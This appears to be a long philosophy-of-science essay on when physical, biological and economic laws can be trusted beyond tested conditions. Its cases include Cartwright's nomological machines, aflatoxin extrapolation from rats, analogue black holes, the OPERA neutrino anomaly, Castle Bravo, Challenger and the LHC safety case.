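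Cartwright calls an arrangement that produces regular behaviour a nomological machine. Many need a shield, such as a battery's casing or an acorn's shell. The solar system works without one, which she considers unusual. She uses lasers to argue that a fundamental theory can do little alone. Quantum theory is essential to understanding them, but predicting what a real laser will do also takes classical physics, knowledge of materials and clever engineering.

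Another of Cartwright's examples is a metal bar that lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless someone is hammering one end. Defenders of universal laws reply that the rule is exact if there is no external stress on the bar. Cartwright answers that physics has no rule for deriving a particular stress from the description "the bar is being hammered".

For some hammers there is such a rule. If a steel rod strikes the end of a steel bar of the same width at speed $v$, the stress is

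$$\sigma=\tfrac12\rho c v$$

where $\rho$ is the density of steel and $c$ the speed of sound in it. At one metre per second this is about 20 million pascals, enough to shorten the part of the bar that the shock has reached by 0.1 millimetres per metre. Warming the bar by 10 °C lengthens it by 0.12 millimetres per metre, so the blow nearly cancels the expansion. Paper is harder, but in 2005 Anders Andersen, Umberto Pesavento and Jane Wang solved the equations of fluid flow for thin plates falling through water and reproduced the fluttering and tumbling they had filmed. Those equations come from applying $F=ma$ to small parcels of fluid.

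Cartwright could reply that a flat-ended rod and a rigid plate in still water are also arranged set-ups. That is fair, but they are more like a hammer and a banknote than a ball in a vacuum is, and the law held for both.

### Replies from Sklar and Hoefer

Lawrence Sklar, another philosopher of science, replied to Cartwright in 2003. He accepts that scientists use many concepts and methods, but thinks this variety reflects how scientists work and does not limit the scope of the laws. As Cartwright reports his argument, the content of current theories of fundamental particles implies that they apply to everything made of those particles, including a banknote.

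This shows what the theories imply, but not how well the evidence supports those implications. Newton's law of gravity also applied to every pair of bodies in the universe, yet it predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly. Experiments in arranged set-ups cannot distinguish a universal law from its rival, Cartwright's conditional law.

Carl Hoefer gives a reason to prefer the universal one. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is much the same as one in a living room, so the simplest assumption is that the same equation governs both. Working through Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for hydrogen persuaded him. The atom's stability and the energies of its spectral lines follow from the equation without adjustment. Cartwright prefers to describe nature in terms of capacities, such as a charge's capacity to attract an opposite charge. Hoefer objects that this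 capacity alone would lead us to expect the electron and the proton to collide.

He slightly overstates the success when he calls the match with hydrogen's spectrum precise. Schrödinger's equation leaves out relativity, so it misses the fine structure that Sommerfeld's formula had given in 1916. But the tiny discrepancy doesn't affect his comparison with capacities.

Hoefer's main complaint is that Cartwright demands too much. She would not accept that Schrödinger's equation holds for the burning fuel in a car engine unless someone could produce a proper model of it. Hoefer thinks this comes close to trusting laws only where people have already shown that they hold, which amounts to refusing to make inductions at all. He includes her reply that a theory holds wherever its concepts can correctly describe everything relevant, inside or outside a laboratory. She doubts that quantum mechanics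 can represent all the different influences on the hydrogen atoms in his example.

For ordinary matter, physicists do have a general recipe. Ellis (2023), in *Quantum physics and biology*, gives the energy function that goes into Schrödinger's equation. In a compact form it is

$$H=\sum_j\frac{p_j^2}{2m_j}+\sum_{j<k}\frac{q_jq_k}{4\pi\epsilon_0 r_{jk}}$$

where the sums run over all the electrons and nuclei, with momenta $p$, masses $m$, charges $q$ and separations $r$. Anyone can write this down for the contents of a cylinder. The difficulty is solving it. A water molecule has ten electrons, and recording their joint state with only ten points along each direction would take $10^{30}$ numbers. The chemist Walter Kohn said in his Nobel lecture that traditional methods of this kind hit a wall at roughly ten atoms.

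When scientists can write down the equation for a messy system but can't solve it, they have no failed prediction to count against the law, which weakens Cartwright's case. She also writes that she is sure that attempts to extend theories into new domains have failed far more often than they have succeeded. She gives no count, and a failed attempt might mean either that the law gave a wrong answer or that nobody could get an answer from it.

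Her alternative also relies on the kind of induction she criticizes, because anyone who uses a capacity outside the laboratory has to extrapolate. She thinks we can infer that charges and masses have the same capacities outside the laboratory, even if the laws don't hold there. But she says in a footnote that it is far harder to show that a mass contributes the same pull when other forces are acting than to measure its pull alone.

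Hoefer's weakest point is that he doesn't defend the current laws of physics. He thinks quantum mechanics and general relativity are both false in some respects, and argues only that some perfect set of mathematical laws exists for future physicists to find. If physics were already finished, with no better laws left to find, he says he would have to concede that Cartwright's view was more accurate. The existence of perfect laws is little help to someone who wants to know whether today's equations will work in an engine. Sklar's claim that present theories are nearly true everywhere would help, but as Hoefer points out, it is harder to defend.

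Cartwright says she sees nothing to lose in making small inductions instead of large ones, except the chance of believing something true without strong evidence. This is sound advice for deciding what to rely on, but it is less useful for judging which steps are small. Going from one falling plate to a slightly more flexible one looks small, but going from hydrogen to helium also looked small and turned out not to be.

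### Does known physics cover brains?

Cartwright also asks whether every part of a large object has a quantum state. She cites Willis Lamb, the physicist who discovered the Lamb shift, for the view that quantum states occur only when people or nature prepare them. Sean Carroll and the mathematician George Ellis disagree about whether every part of a living brain has a quantum state.

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Carroll applies his argument about everyday life to the brain, which contains about $10^{27}$ particles. Its chemical and electrical processes involve less than 100 electronvolts per interaction, a billion times below his cutoff for the Core Theory. The brain's particles are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If we divide the brain into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, about $2\times10^{-10}$ centimetres, there is less than one particle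 for every 100,000 cubes.

The theory is also local, which means that an electron responds only to the fields at its own location. In *Consciousness and Downward Causation* (2016), Carroll writes that it therefore makes no difference whether the electron is in a nail, a brain or empty space. His earlier post *Downward Causation* (2011) says that there are already as many equations for atoms and forces as there are unknowns. Adding an influence from a higher level would normally leave the equations with no consistent solution.

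Ellis (2020) accepts that electrons obey the same laws in a brain as elsewhere. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* responds to the physicist Carlo Rovelli, whose position is close to Carroll's, and lists as common ground that context does not affect the basic laws. Ellis says that higher-level structure determines what those laws lead to. His favourite example is a channel in the wall of a nerve cell, a protein with four paddles that move when the voltage changes. Potassium ions can pass through the channel only when it is open. The physics of an ion is the same whether the channel is open or closed, but whether the ion passes depends on the channel, and the channel depends on the state of the cell.

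Rovelli replies that the channel's shape is an arrangement of particles, so a full microscopic description already includes it. He imagines two planets where people play chess with slightly different castling rules. The rules could differ only if the players' memories, and therefore the connections in their brains, also differed.

Ellis answers that a brain is an open system, so its present state cannot determine its future. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* he gives the example of a runner whose heart speeds up after a starting gun fires, which nobody could have predicted from the runner's own atoms. Rovelli has already allowed for this by including everything outside the brain that affects it. Ellis also answers that quantum events are random, so even the state of the whole universe would not determine the outcome. But Rovelli claims only that the microscopic state fixes the probabilities.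 If higher-level structure changed those probabilities, it would change the laws, which Ellis says it does not do. If it does not change the probabilities, it is unclear what it adds beyond a more useful description.

Ellis's more distinctive claim is that a brain has no single quantum state. Ellis argues that quantum theory applies everywhere in small patches, and that the size of a patch depends on how isolated it is, not simply on energy or length. Carroll's equation takes the quantum state of a whole system, such as a brain, and gives its later state. If no such state exists, the equation has nothing to work on. The positions compare as follows:

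| Question | Carroll | Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| Do electrons obey different basic laws in a brain? | No | No |
| Can a single quantum state describe a whole brain? | Yes | No |
| Would a complete microscopic description, including outside influences, fix the probabilities of what happens next? | Yes | No |

Ellis's main argument for the second "no" is that Schrödinger's equation is linear, meaning that the sum of two solutions is also a solution, while a thermostat does not behave linearly. It brings a cold room and a very cold room to the same temperature, and every cell contains thousands of similar feedback loops. The argument doesn't work as it stands, because an equation can be linear in the state while measurable quantities such as temperature behave in very non-linear ways. In classical physics, for example, the equation for how a probability distribution changes over time is also linear,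 even for a room with a thermostat.

Carroll's argument is weakest where he concedes that some forces might depend on how particles are arranged. Particle experiments usually involve only a few particles at a time, so they do not rule out such forces. His confidence on this point comes from locality, which physicists have tested mostly in simpler systems. Some evidence comes from living people. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they took in matched the energy they gave off to within about 0.2% on average. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so an imbalance of 1% in the brain alone might just have escaped notice. These results are good evidence against large violations of energy conservation, but they are far weaker than the evidence from colliders.

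The disagreement makes almost no difference to a neurologist. Decoherence is almost immediate in warm, wet tissue, so a brain with one quantum state should look the same as a brain with many local ones. The experiments with sodium clusters are relevant, but a cluster in a vacuum is very different from a cell. Carroll says that we can test whether large-scale structure influences the laws, and that there is basically no evidence that it does.

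### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists rarely have an equation that covers both a mouse and a person. They experiment on an animal and infer what would happen in people, which is safe only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. But it seems that to check this, scientists would have to know how the process they are studying works in people, and then they would not need the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle.

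Steel's proposed solution, in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, is to compare only part of the process. Scientists first work out the steps in the animal, then check those where earlier experience suggests that species are likely to differ. They can often skip the early steps, because any early difference that matters should also show up in later steps.

One of his cases is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. In 1974 Gerald Wogan's group at MIT published the results of feeding it to rats:

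| Aflatoxin in the diet (parts per billion) | Rats with liver cancer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 18 |
| 1 | 2 of 22 |
| 5 | 1 of 22 |
| 15 | 4 of 21 |
| 50 | 20 of 25 |
| 100 | 28 of 28 |

Adult mice, unlike rats, can eat about 10,000 parts per billion without developing tumours. The question is whether people respond more like rats or mice.

In rats, mice and people, liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive form that can bind to DNA and cause mutations. Other enzymes can neutralise the reactive form first. Animals often differ in how they break down poisons, and mouse liver neutralises this one's reactive form at least 50 times as fast as rat liver. Consistent with this, about 43 times as much aflatoxin binds to DNA in a rat's liver as in a mouse's at the same dose by body weight. Samples of human liver neutralise the reactive form even more slowly than rat liver, so people should respond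 to aflatoxin more like rats than like mice.

Researchers could learn this from small samples of human tissue without already knowing how liver cancer develops in people, so they avoided the circle. A study of 18,244 men in Shanghai later supported the inference. Men with traces of aflatoxin in their urine were 3.4 times as likely to develop liver cancer as men with neither aflatoxin nor hepatitis B.

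The rat experiments were much less useful for estimating the size of the risk. In the same study, hepatitis B alone multiplied the risk by 7.3, and the virus and aflatoxin together multiplied it by 59. Wogan's rats did not carry the virus, so testing more of them could not have revealed the combined effect. Steel's method is much better for deciding whether a substance is harmful than for deciding how harmful it is.

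Comparing animals with people also depends on knowing where to look for differences. In 2006 six volunteers in London took an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that macaques had tolerated. All six became critically ill. The developers had found that the molecule the antibody binds to matched in the two species. Later work suggested that the difference lay in which immune cells carry that molecule. Some human cells that can release large amounts of inflammatory signals have it, but the corresponding macaque cells do not. The circularity therefore remains in a weaker form, because scientists need to know something about people to guess which steps may differ.

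### Basic research and external validity

Tudor Baetu argued in 2016 that basic research raises two further problems. Early in a project, nobody knows a mechanism's steps in any species, so biologists cannot compare them across species. Later, the mechanisms described in textbooks are usually composites. Biologists may have found one step in yeast, another in mouse cells and a third in a line of human tumour cells, without ever observing the complete sequence in a single organism.

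The risk of error grows with the number of steps in a mechanism. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of working the same way in people, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Baetu answers that researchers treat results from a well-chosen substitute as evidence, but not as enough to settle a claim about the target, and that they keep testing the composite picture as they work. This seems right as a description of good practice, though it doesn't much help someone who needs an answer before the tests are finished.

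Researchers often ask about a result's "external validity", meaning whether it also holds in other settings. In *Against External Validity* (2019), Julian Reiss argues that this question encourages poor reasoning, because people start from a result they consider secure and then look for grounds to apply it elsewhere. He thinks they should start from the claim about the target system, ask what evidence it needs and which alternative explanations they must rule out, and treat the experiment as one piece of evidence among several.

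The aflatoxin case suits his approach. The evidence of harm to people comes from the Shanghai study, the human liver samples and the rats together, so it would be odd to describe the conclusion as a result about rats that scientists extended to people. His approach makes less difference for a new chemical that no person has encountered. Animal experiments may then be nearly all the evidence there is, and someone still has to decide how much they show about people.

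### Mayer's test for economics

Economists face the same problem with theories whose assumptions they know to be false. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that false assumptions don't matter if the predictions are good. He compared economics with the law of falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum. The law still works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather.

In 1999 Thomas Mayer pointed out that this defence depends on having predictions to check. When economists apply a theory to a case where nobody has checked its predictions, its assumptions become relevant again. He proposed asking whether those assumptions, even if false, are at least as close to the truth in the new case as in the tested ones.

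The schoolbook pendulum formula relies on a simplifying assumption that makes the force on the weight about 0.1% too strong at 5 degrees and 57% too strong at 90 degrees. Because the assumption fits wide swings far worse, Mayer's test correctly counts against using the formula for them, without any measurement of a wide swing. A theory of prices that assumes many small sellers would pass the test if economists extended it from wheat to rice, but not if they extended it to large passenger jets, a market that two companies dominate.

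Mayer's test needs less knowledge than Steel's method, because a theory's stated assumptions are usually easier to list than the steps of a disease. But failing to meet an assumption matters only if the prediction is sensitive to it, and unstated assumptions can't be checked. Cartwright mentions Robert Lucas's example of a well-confirmed relation between two economy-wide quantities, which may break down when a government tries to exploit it because people notice the policy and change their behaviour. The relation depended on people behaving as before, as they had in all the data that supported it.

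### Black holes made of sound

Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes should give off faint heat radiation. A black hole with the Sun's mass would have a temperature of about $6\times10^{-8}$ kelvins, far colder than the background radiation around it, so there is almost no hope of detecting this directly. In 1981 William Unruh suggested a substitute. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point are swept along and cannot return, as light cannot return from inside a black hole. The same calculation then predicts heat-like sound from the boundary, at a temperature of

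$$T=\frac{\hbar}{2\pi k}\,\kappa$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. In the fluid, $\kappa$ is the rate at which the difference between the speed of the flow and the speed of sound changes with distance. For a black hole of mass $M$ it is $c^3/4GM$.

In 2011 Silke Weinfurtner's group reported a version of the effect with surface waves in a water tank. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum version in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. His group later measured a temperature of about a third of a billionth of a kelvin, in agreement with the prediction. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) accepts Steinhauer's 2016 result as conclusive for the condensate, while *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) says the experimental status of such results is not fully settled.

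The experiments are interesting because Hawking's calculation has a known weakness. It traces the radiation back to the edge of the black hole, where the wavelengths become shorter than any at which physicists trust their theories. The equations for sound in a fluid similarly fail at distances close to the spacing of its atoms. If the radiation appears anyway, the prediction can hold, at least in a fluid, even though the equations used to derive it fail at short distances.

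Philosophers disagree about what this shows about black holes. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* argues that such experiments can provide the same type of evidence as conventional ones, and that successes in several different media could make the support conclusive. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) replies that this begs the question, because the results count as evidence about black holes only if black holes and fluids are alike in the relevant way, and nobody knows whether they are. This is the extrapolator's circle again, and Steel's solution does not work here because researchers cannot sample a black hole as they can a human liver.

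*Analogue gravity and its scientific confirmatory role* (2023) defends the experiments by appealing to structuralism, which here means that the two systems share a mathematical structure. It concludes that an analogue can confirm the original phenomenon if the analogue can simulate that phenomenon. Critics doubt that this condition is met, because the shared equations may fail close to the black hole.

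*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* takes a middle position. Using Bayes' rule, it finds that results from fluids can support Hawking's prediction, but that this support levels off before it becomes conclusive, even with a huge variety of experiments. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a single cause determines whether the radiation appears in all the laboratory media and in black holes, a 30% chance that a single cause covers only the laboratory media, and a 40% chance that each system is independent. Suppose also that, before any experiment, each system has a 50% chance of producing the radiation.

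| Different media in which the effect appears | Probability that black holes radiate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 |

The successes soon make it very unlikely that every medium is independent. But they don't change the odds between a shared cause that includes black holes and one that covers only the laboratory, because both theories predict the successes equally well. A critic who starts by giving the first possibility 5% and the second 55% would end at 0.54, however many media physicists tried.

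So the charge of begging the question is too strong if it means that fluids can never provide evidence, since anyone who gives the shared cause some probability should become more confident. But how confident they end up depends mainly on how likely they thought the shared cause was beforehand. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold have argued that, under certain conditions, the radiation should hardly depend on short-distance details. Physicists can show that fluids meet these conditions, but they would need a better theory of gravity at short distances to know whether black holes do too.

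## Acting on predictions that cannot be tested first

People often have to act on a theory before anyone can check the prediction that matters. Engineers reject designs that a theory implies can't work, and governments allow experiments that a theory implies are harmless. In 2003, for example, a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider relied on the untested prediction that black holes radiate.

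### Postulates of impotence

The mathematician Edmund Whittaker gave the name "postulates of impotence" to principles that rule something out however people try to do it. *No-way physics* (Crease, 2007) gives as examples the second law of thermodynamics, by which heat can't pass unaided from a colder body to a warmer one, and the ban on travelling faster than light. Whittaker said that no finite number of experiments leads directly to such a postulate, which he called "the assertion of a conviction" that every attempt will fail. *Whittaker's correlation of physics and philosophy* (McConnell, 1958) explains that he nevertheless thought people had formed this conviction through countless experiments, and that he rejected Arthur Eddington's view that the basic laws are wholly subjective.

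The light-speed limit comes from relativity. The energy of a particle with mass $m$ and speed $v$ is

$$E=\frac{mc^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

which grows without limit as $v$ approaches $c$. CERN's earlier electron–positron collider gave each electron about 104 GeV. By Newton's formula for kinetic energy, the electrons should have moved at about 640 times the speed of light. They actually moved about 4 millimetres per second slower than light.

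This rules out pushing an ordinary object past the limit, but a signal might get there some other way. The more general objection concerns the order of events. If a signal travels at speed $u$ for a time $t$, an observer moving at speed $v$ in the same direction measures its travel time as

$$t'=\frac{t\,(1-uv/c^2)}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

When $u$ is twice the speed of light and $v$ is more than half the speed of light, $t'$ is negative, so for this observer the signal arrives before it leaves. With two such signals, someone could receive a reply before asking the question. But the argument depends on relativity applying to the new signals too, and someone who doubts that it does could still doubt that faster-than-light signals are impossible.

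### Is ignorance a shrinking stock?

People who hope for interstellar travel often argue in internet forums that today's limits will be overturned, as earlier theories were. One reply compares ignorance of physics to a non-renewable resource that was vast four hundred years ago and that physicists have been using up ever since. What remains is mostly in a few areas, such as quantum gravity and cosmology, so past upheavals are a poor guide to how many are still to come.

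This is a fair objection to projecting a constant rate of upheaval, but nobody can measure the stock. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity the year after. Defenders of the reply can point out that physics in 1894 had obvious gaps. Physicists couldn't explain why atoms combine or what keeps the Sun shining, and today they can explain both. That supports Carroll's confidence about everyday conditions, but it gives much less support to claims about conditions nobody has reached, where a gap may not be visible in advance.

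The optimists also tend to confuse physical limits with practical ones. Engineers once thought that a telephone line could carry at most 9,600 bits per second, but modems later did far better. Claude Shannon's 1948 formula gives a limit of about 36,000 bits per second for a line with typical noise, and ordinary modems reached 33,600. The 56,000-bit modems that followed were consistent with the formula because they avoided a noisy conversion at one end of the line, which raised the limit.

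### Limits that outlived their theories

In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that no heat engine can do better than a reversible one, which can also run backwards and pump heat from cold to hot. A better engine could drive the reversible one backwards, return all the heat to where it started and still have work to spare. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

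where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold sides. Carnot thought that heat was caloric, the fluid on Laudan's list of discarded ideas. Physicists gave up caloric around 1850, but Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, were able to repair the argument and keep its conclusion. Very little in it had depended on what heat is.

The second law survived in a weaker form. In statistical mechanics, heat can flow by chance from a colder body to a hotter one, but this is extremely unlikely for anything large. A billionth of a joule is less likely to pass from a body at 20 °C to one at 30 °C than the reverse, by a factor with about 3.5 billion digits. Exceptions do occur in very small systems. In 2002 Genmiao Wang's group in Australia watched a microscopic latex bead in water and recorded falls in entropy that lasted up to about two seconds. Engineers can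 still reject perpetual-motion machines, but now because the necessary violations of the law are too improbable to happen in practice, rather than because they are impossible.

Other limits were stated too broadly. Chemists were right that no chemical reaction turns one element into another, but nuclear reactions, with about a million times the energy per atom, do. Parity conservation failed for the weak force. Around 1930, Niels Bohr was willing to give up energy conservation to explain beta decay, but the law survived because Wolfgang Pauli's proposed neutrino carried off the missing energy. Parity conservation and energy conservation both express symmetries, so a limit can fail even when it rests on a symmetry. The difference in 1956 was that physicists had tested energy conservation in beta decay but had not tested parity conservation there.

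A new theory can also add a limit. Newton's mechanics sets no maximum speed, but relativity does. So the possibility that physics will change is not in itself a reason to expect fewer limits.

Letting people look for loopholes does little harm. Crease describes how Pascual Jordan tried to escape a restriction in the new quantum mechanics by imagining a microscope frozen to absolute zero. This seems to have prompted Heisenberg to think about how an instrument disturbs what it measures, which led him to the uncertainty principle. Maxwell's imaginary demon, which sorts fast molecules from slow ones, also helped physicists understand the second law of thermodynamics.

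### What a theory can rule out

A physicist's forum post, *ftl travel and scientific realism*, separates three claims about faster-than-light travel. Calling it probably impossible requires relativity to be right about most things, with no special reason to expect an exception here. Calling it impossible requires relativity to be right about this case. Calling it fundamentally impossible requires relativity to be right about everything, including what space and time are. Someone deciding whether to fund a starship needs only the first and weakest claim. The physicist accepts that relativity could turn out to approximate another theory, as Newton's theory approximates relativity, and guesses that faster-than-light travel might be possible only where space and time themselves are close to breaking down.

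Baron, Le Bihan and Read (2025), in *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, offer a general rule for such judgements. It concerns effective theories, a term they apply in every science, not only physics. Each model of such a theory (each solution of its equations) approximates part of a way the world could be, provided the model is within the theory's domain. Newton's theory can therefore still show what kinds of planetary system are possible, although physicists have replaced it. Its solutions with planets moving at twice the speed of light are no guide to what is possible, because they are outside its domain. The rule also allows exceptions where well-supported principles count against a particular model.

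One objection is that people learn a theory's domain only in retrospect, as they did with Newton's. Baron and colleagues reply that the domain is just the set of circumstances in which the theory fits what people observe, so people can identify it without a successor theory. If scientists have looked hard for violations in those circumstances and found none, they can be confident, though not certain.

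This makes the rule safer by keeping it close to the tested conditions, but applying it still requires a way to decide when two circumstances count as the same, which can be hard, as it was with Wien's law. The rule is also mainly a guide to what is possible. Calling something impossible requires showing that the theory has left no possibility out, which is harder to support. General relativity has solutions in which a "warp drive" outruns light by distorting the space around it, but they need negative energy in a form that nobody has produced. Whether these solutions describe anything possible depends on a principle about energy that relativity doesn't supply.

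### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011, physicists had to judge an apparent violation of the light-speed limit. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, timed neutrinos over the 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They first reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The effect was six times the estimated uncertainty, and a random fluctuation that large would occur about once in a billion tries.

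In a forum discussion, *Particles break light-speed limit?* (2011), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to bet at 99 to 1 that nobody would be able to send information faster than light. He argued that what happens at any point depends only on its immediate surroundings, which requires a maximum speed, and that this speed is $c$. Others objected that a Newtonian universe is perfectly orderly without a maximum speed. Another contributor pointed out that faster-than-light neutrinos need not carry messages into the past if relativity's symmetry failed and one state of motion were special.

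These objections seem right, but there were better reasons for the bet. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had travelled for about 168,000 years and arrived within hours of its light. At the speed first reported from Italy, they would have arrived about four years early. This evidence wasn't conclusive, because the supernova's neutrinos had about a thousandth of the energy, and an effect that grew with energy could have been too small to detect. The other reason was that experiments can have hidden faults. Even if only one such experiment in a hundred does, a fault is ten million times as common as a one-in-a-billion fluctuation.

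The group later found a badly connected optical fibre and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate. After Adam and colleagues corrected for both, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds, so the result was consistent with travel at the speed of light.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The same reasoning applies to a calculation that something is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

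$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 0.1% chance of disaster if it does. For that reader, the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk.

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
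|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in $10^{40}$ | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

Once the calculated risk is tiny, making it smaller achieves very little. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses helps much more. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

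Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. A 0.1% chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

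It isn't always clear which kind of flaw was responsible. They class Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as a failure of theory, since nobody then knew about radioactive heating. But in 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed, without any new physics, that the Earth could be far older if its interior could flow, which would make Kelvin's error a failure of the model.

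One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. That is true in general, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

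The weak point in the formula is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. There is no published value for this risk, and the 0.1% in the example is invented. People who find a flaw in a safety argument are left with whatever they had reason to believe without it, which may be quite reassuring, so finding a flaw doesn't mean that disaster is likely. The formula shows that people have to estimate this risk using their own judgement, as they do with the starting odds for tied rivals, but it doesn't provide the estimate.

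### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert. They expected it to absorb a neutron and then decay far too slowly to affect the explosion, as happens with slow neutrons. But a neutron with more than about 3 MeV can break lithium-7 apart and release tritium, and the fusion reactions in the bomb produced neutrons of 14 MeV.

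Nuclear theory was adequate, but an auxiliary assumption about which reactions mattered was wrong. The predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty within the model but not for a missing reaction. The United States had exploded a large hydrogen device in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, so it had not tested lithium-7. Checking what earlier experiments could have detected, as Lee and Yang did, would have exposed the gap, and a laboratory could have measured the effect of fast neutrons on lithium-7 beforehand.

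In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch in freezing weather. On the coldest earlier launch, the rubber seals in the booster rockets had been at about 12 °C. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts how engineers at the company that made the boosters recognised this gap and argued for hours against launching, until their managers overruled them. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews. Price concludes that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can ignore it.

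### The collider's safety case

Some critics of the Large Hadron Collider feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. They also feared that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and that a collision could start a bubble of lower energy that would expand and destroy everything.

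Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) set out CERN's answer in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, arguing mainly from cosmic rays. (This is the particle physicist John Ellis, not George Ellis, who disagrees with Carroll about brains.) CERN designed the collider to smash together protons of 7,000 GeV each. A cosmic-ray proton needs about $10^{17}$ electronvolts to release as much energy when it hits a proton at rest, and many have more. About $3\times10^{22}$ such particles have hit the Earth since it formed, while the collider's two main detectors would each see about $10^{17}$ collisions over their planned lifetime.

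| Where cosmic rays have struck | Equivalent number of complete LHC programmes |
|---|---|
| The Earth | About 100,000 |
| The Sun | About a billion |
| All the stars in the visible universe | About $10^{31}$ |

If the collisions themselves were the danger, this would nearly settle the matter without any theory of what happens in them. But the cosmic-ray collisions differ in one important way. Their products keep most of the cosmic ray's speed and may fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider's two beams meet head-on, so some products could be slow enough to stay. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues therefore add further steps:

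1. According to general relativity, gravity between protons is far too weak for the collider to make a black hole. Only some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow it.
2. If black holes did form, they should vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation. Even without it, quantum mechanics implies that whatever a pair of particles can create can decay back into such particles.
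3. If they were somehow stable, most should have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged ones made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect.
4. If they were stable and neutral, they would grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years if space and time had seven or more dimensions. With five or six, they could grow faster, but they would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. Astronomers see many old stars of both kinds.

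The steps support one another. A dangerous black hole would have to keep its mass but lose its charge. The process that would remove its charge depends on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation, so if physicists are wrong about the radiation, the black hole will probably stay charged and step 3 will apply. Ord and colleagues criticize the safety case overall but agree that its layers make it much stronger than any single layer would be.

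The argument from dense stars also depends on auxiliary assumptions. For example, enough of the highest-energy cosmic rays must be protons or light nuclei, because an iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 particles and each collision is correspondingly weaker. But astronomers can investigate these assumptions. The designers of Castle Bravo had no such natural test to check their calculation against.

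### What the critics objected to

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. Even if cosmic rays often destroyed planets, everyone alive to consider the question would live on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the date at which the Earth formed and got a risk below one in $10^{12}$ per year. Their point matters most for the bubble of lower-energy space, which nobody could observe from a safe distance. It matters much less for white dwarfs, because people on the Earth could notice if those stars were missing.

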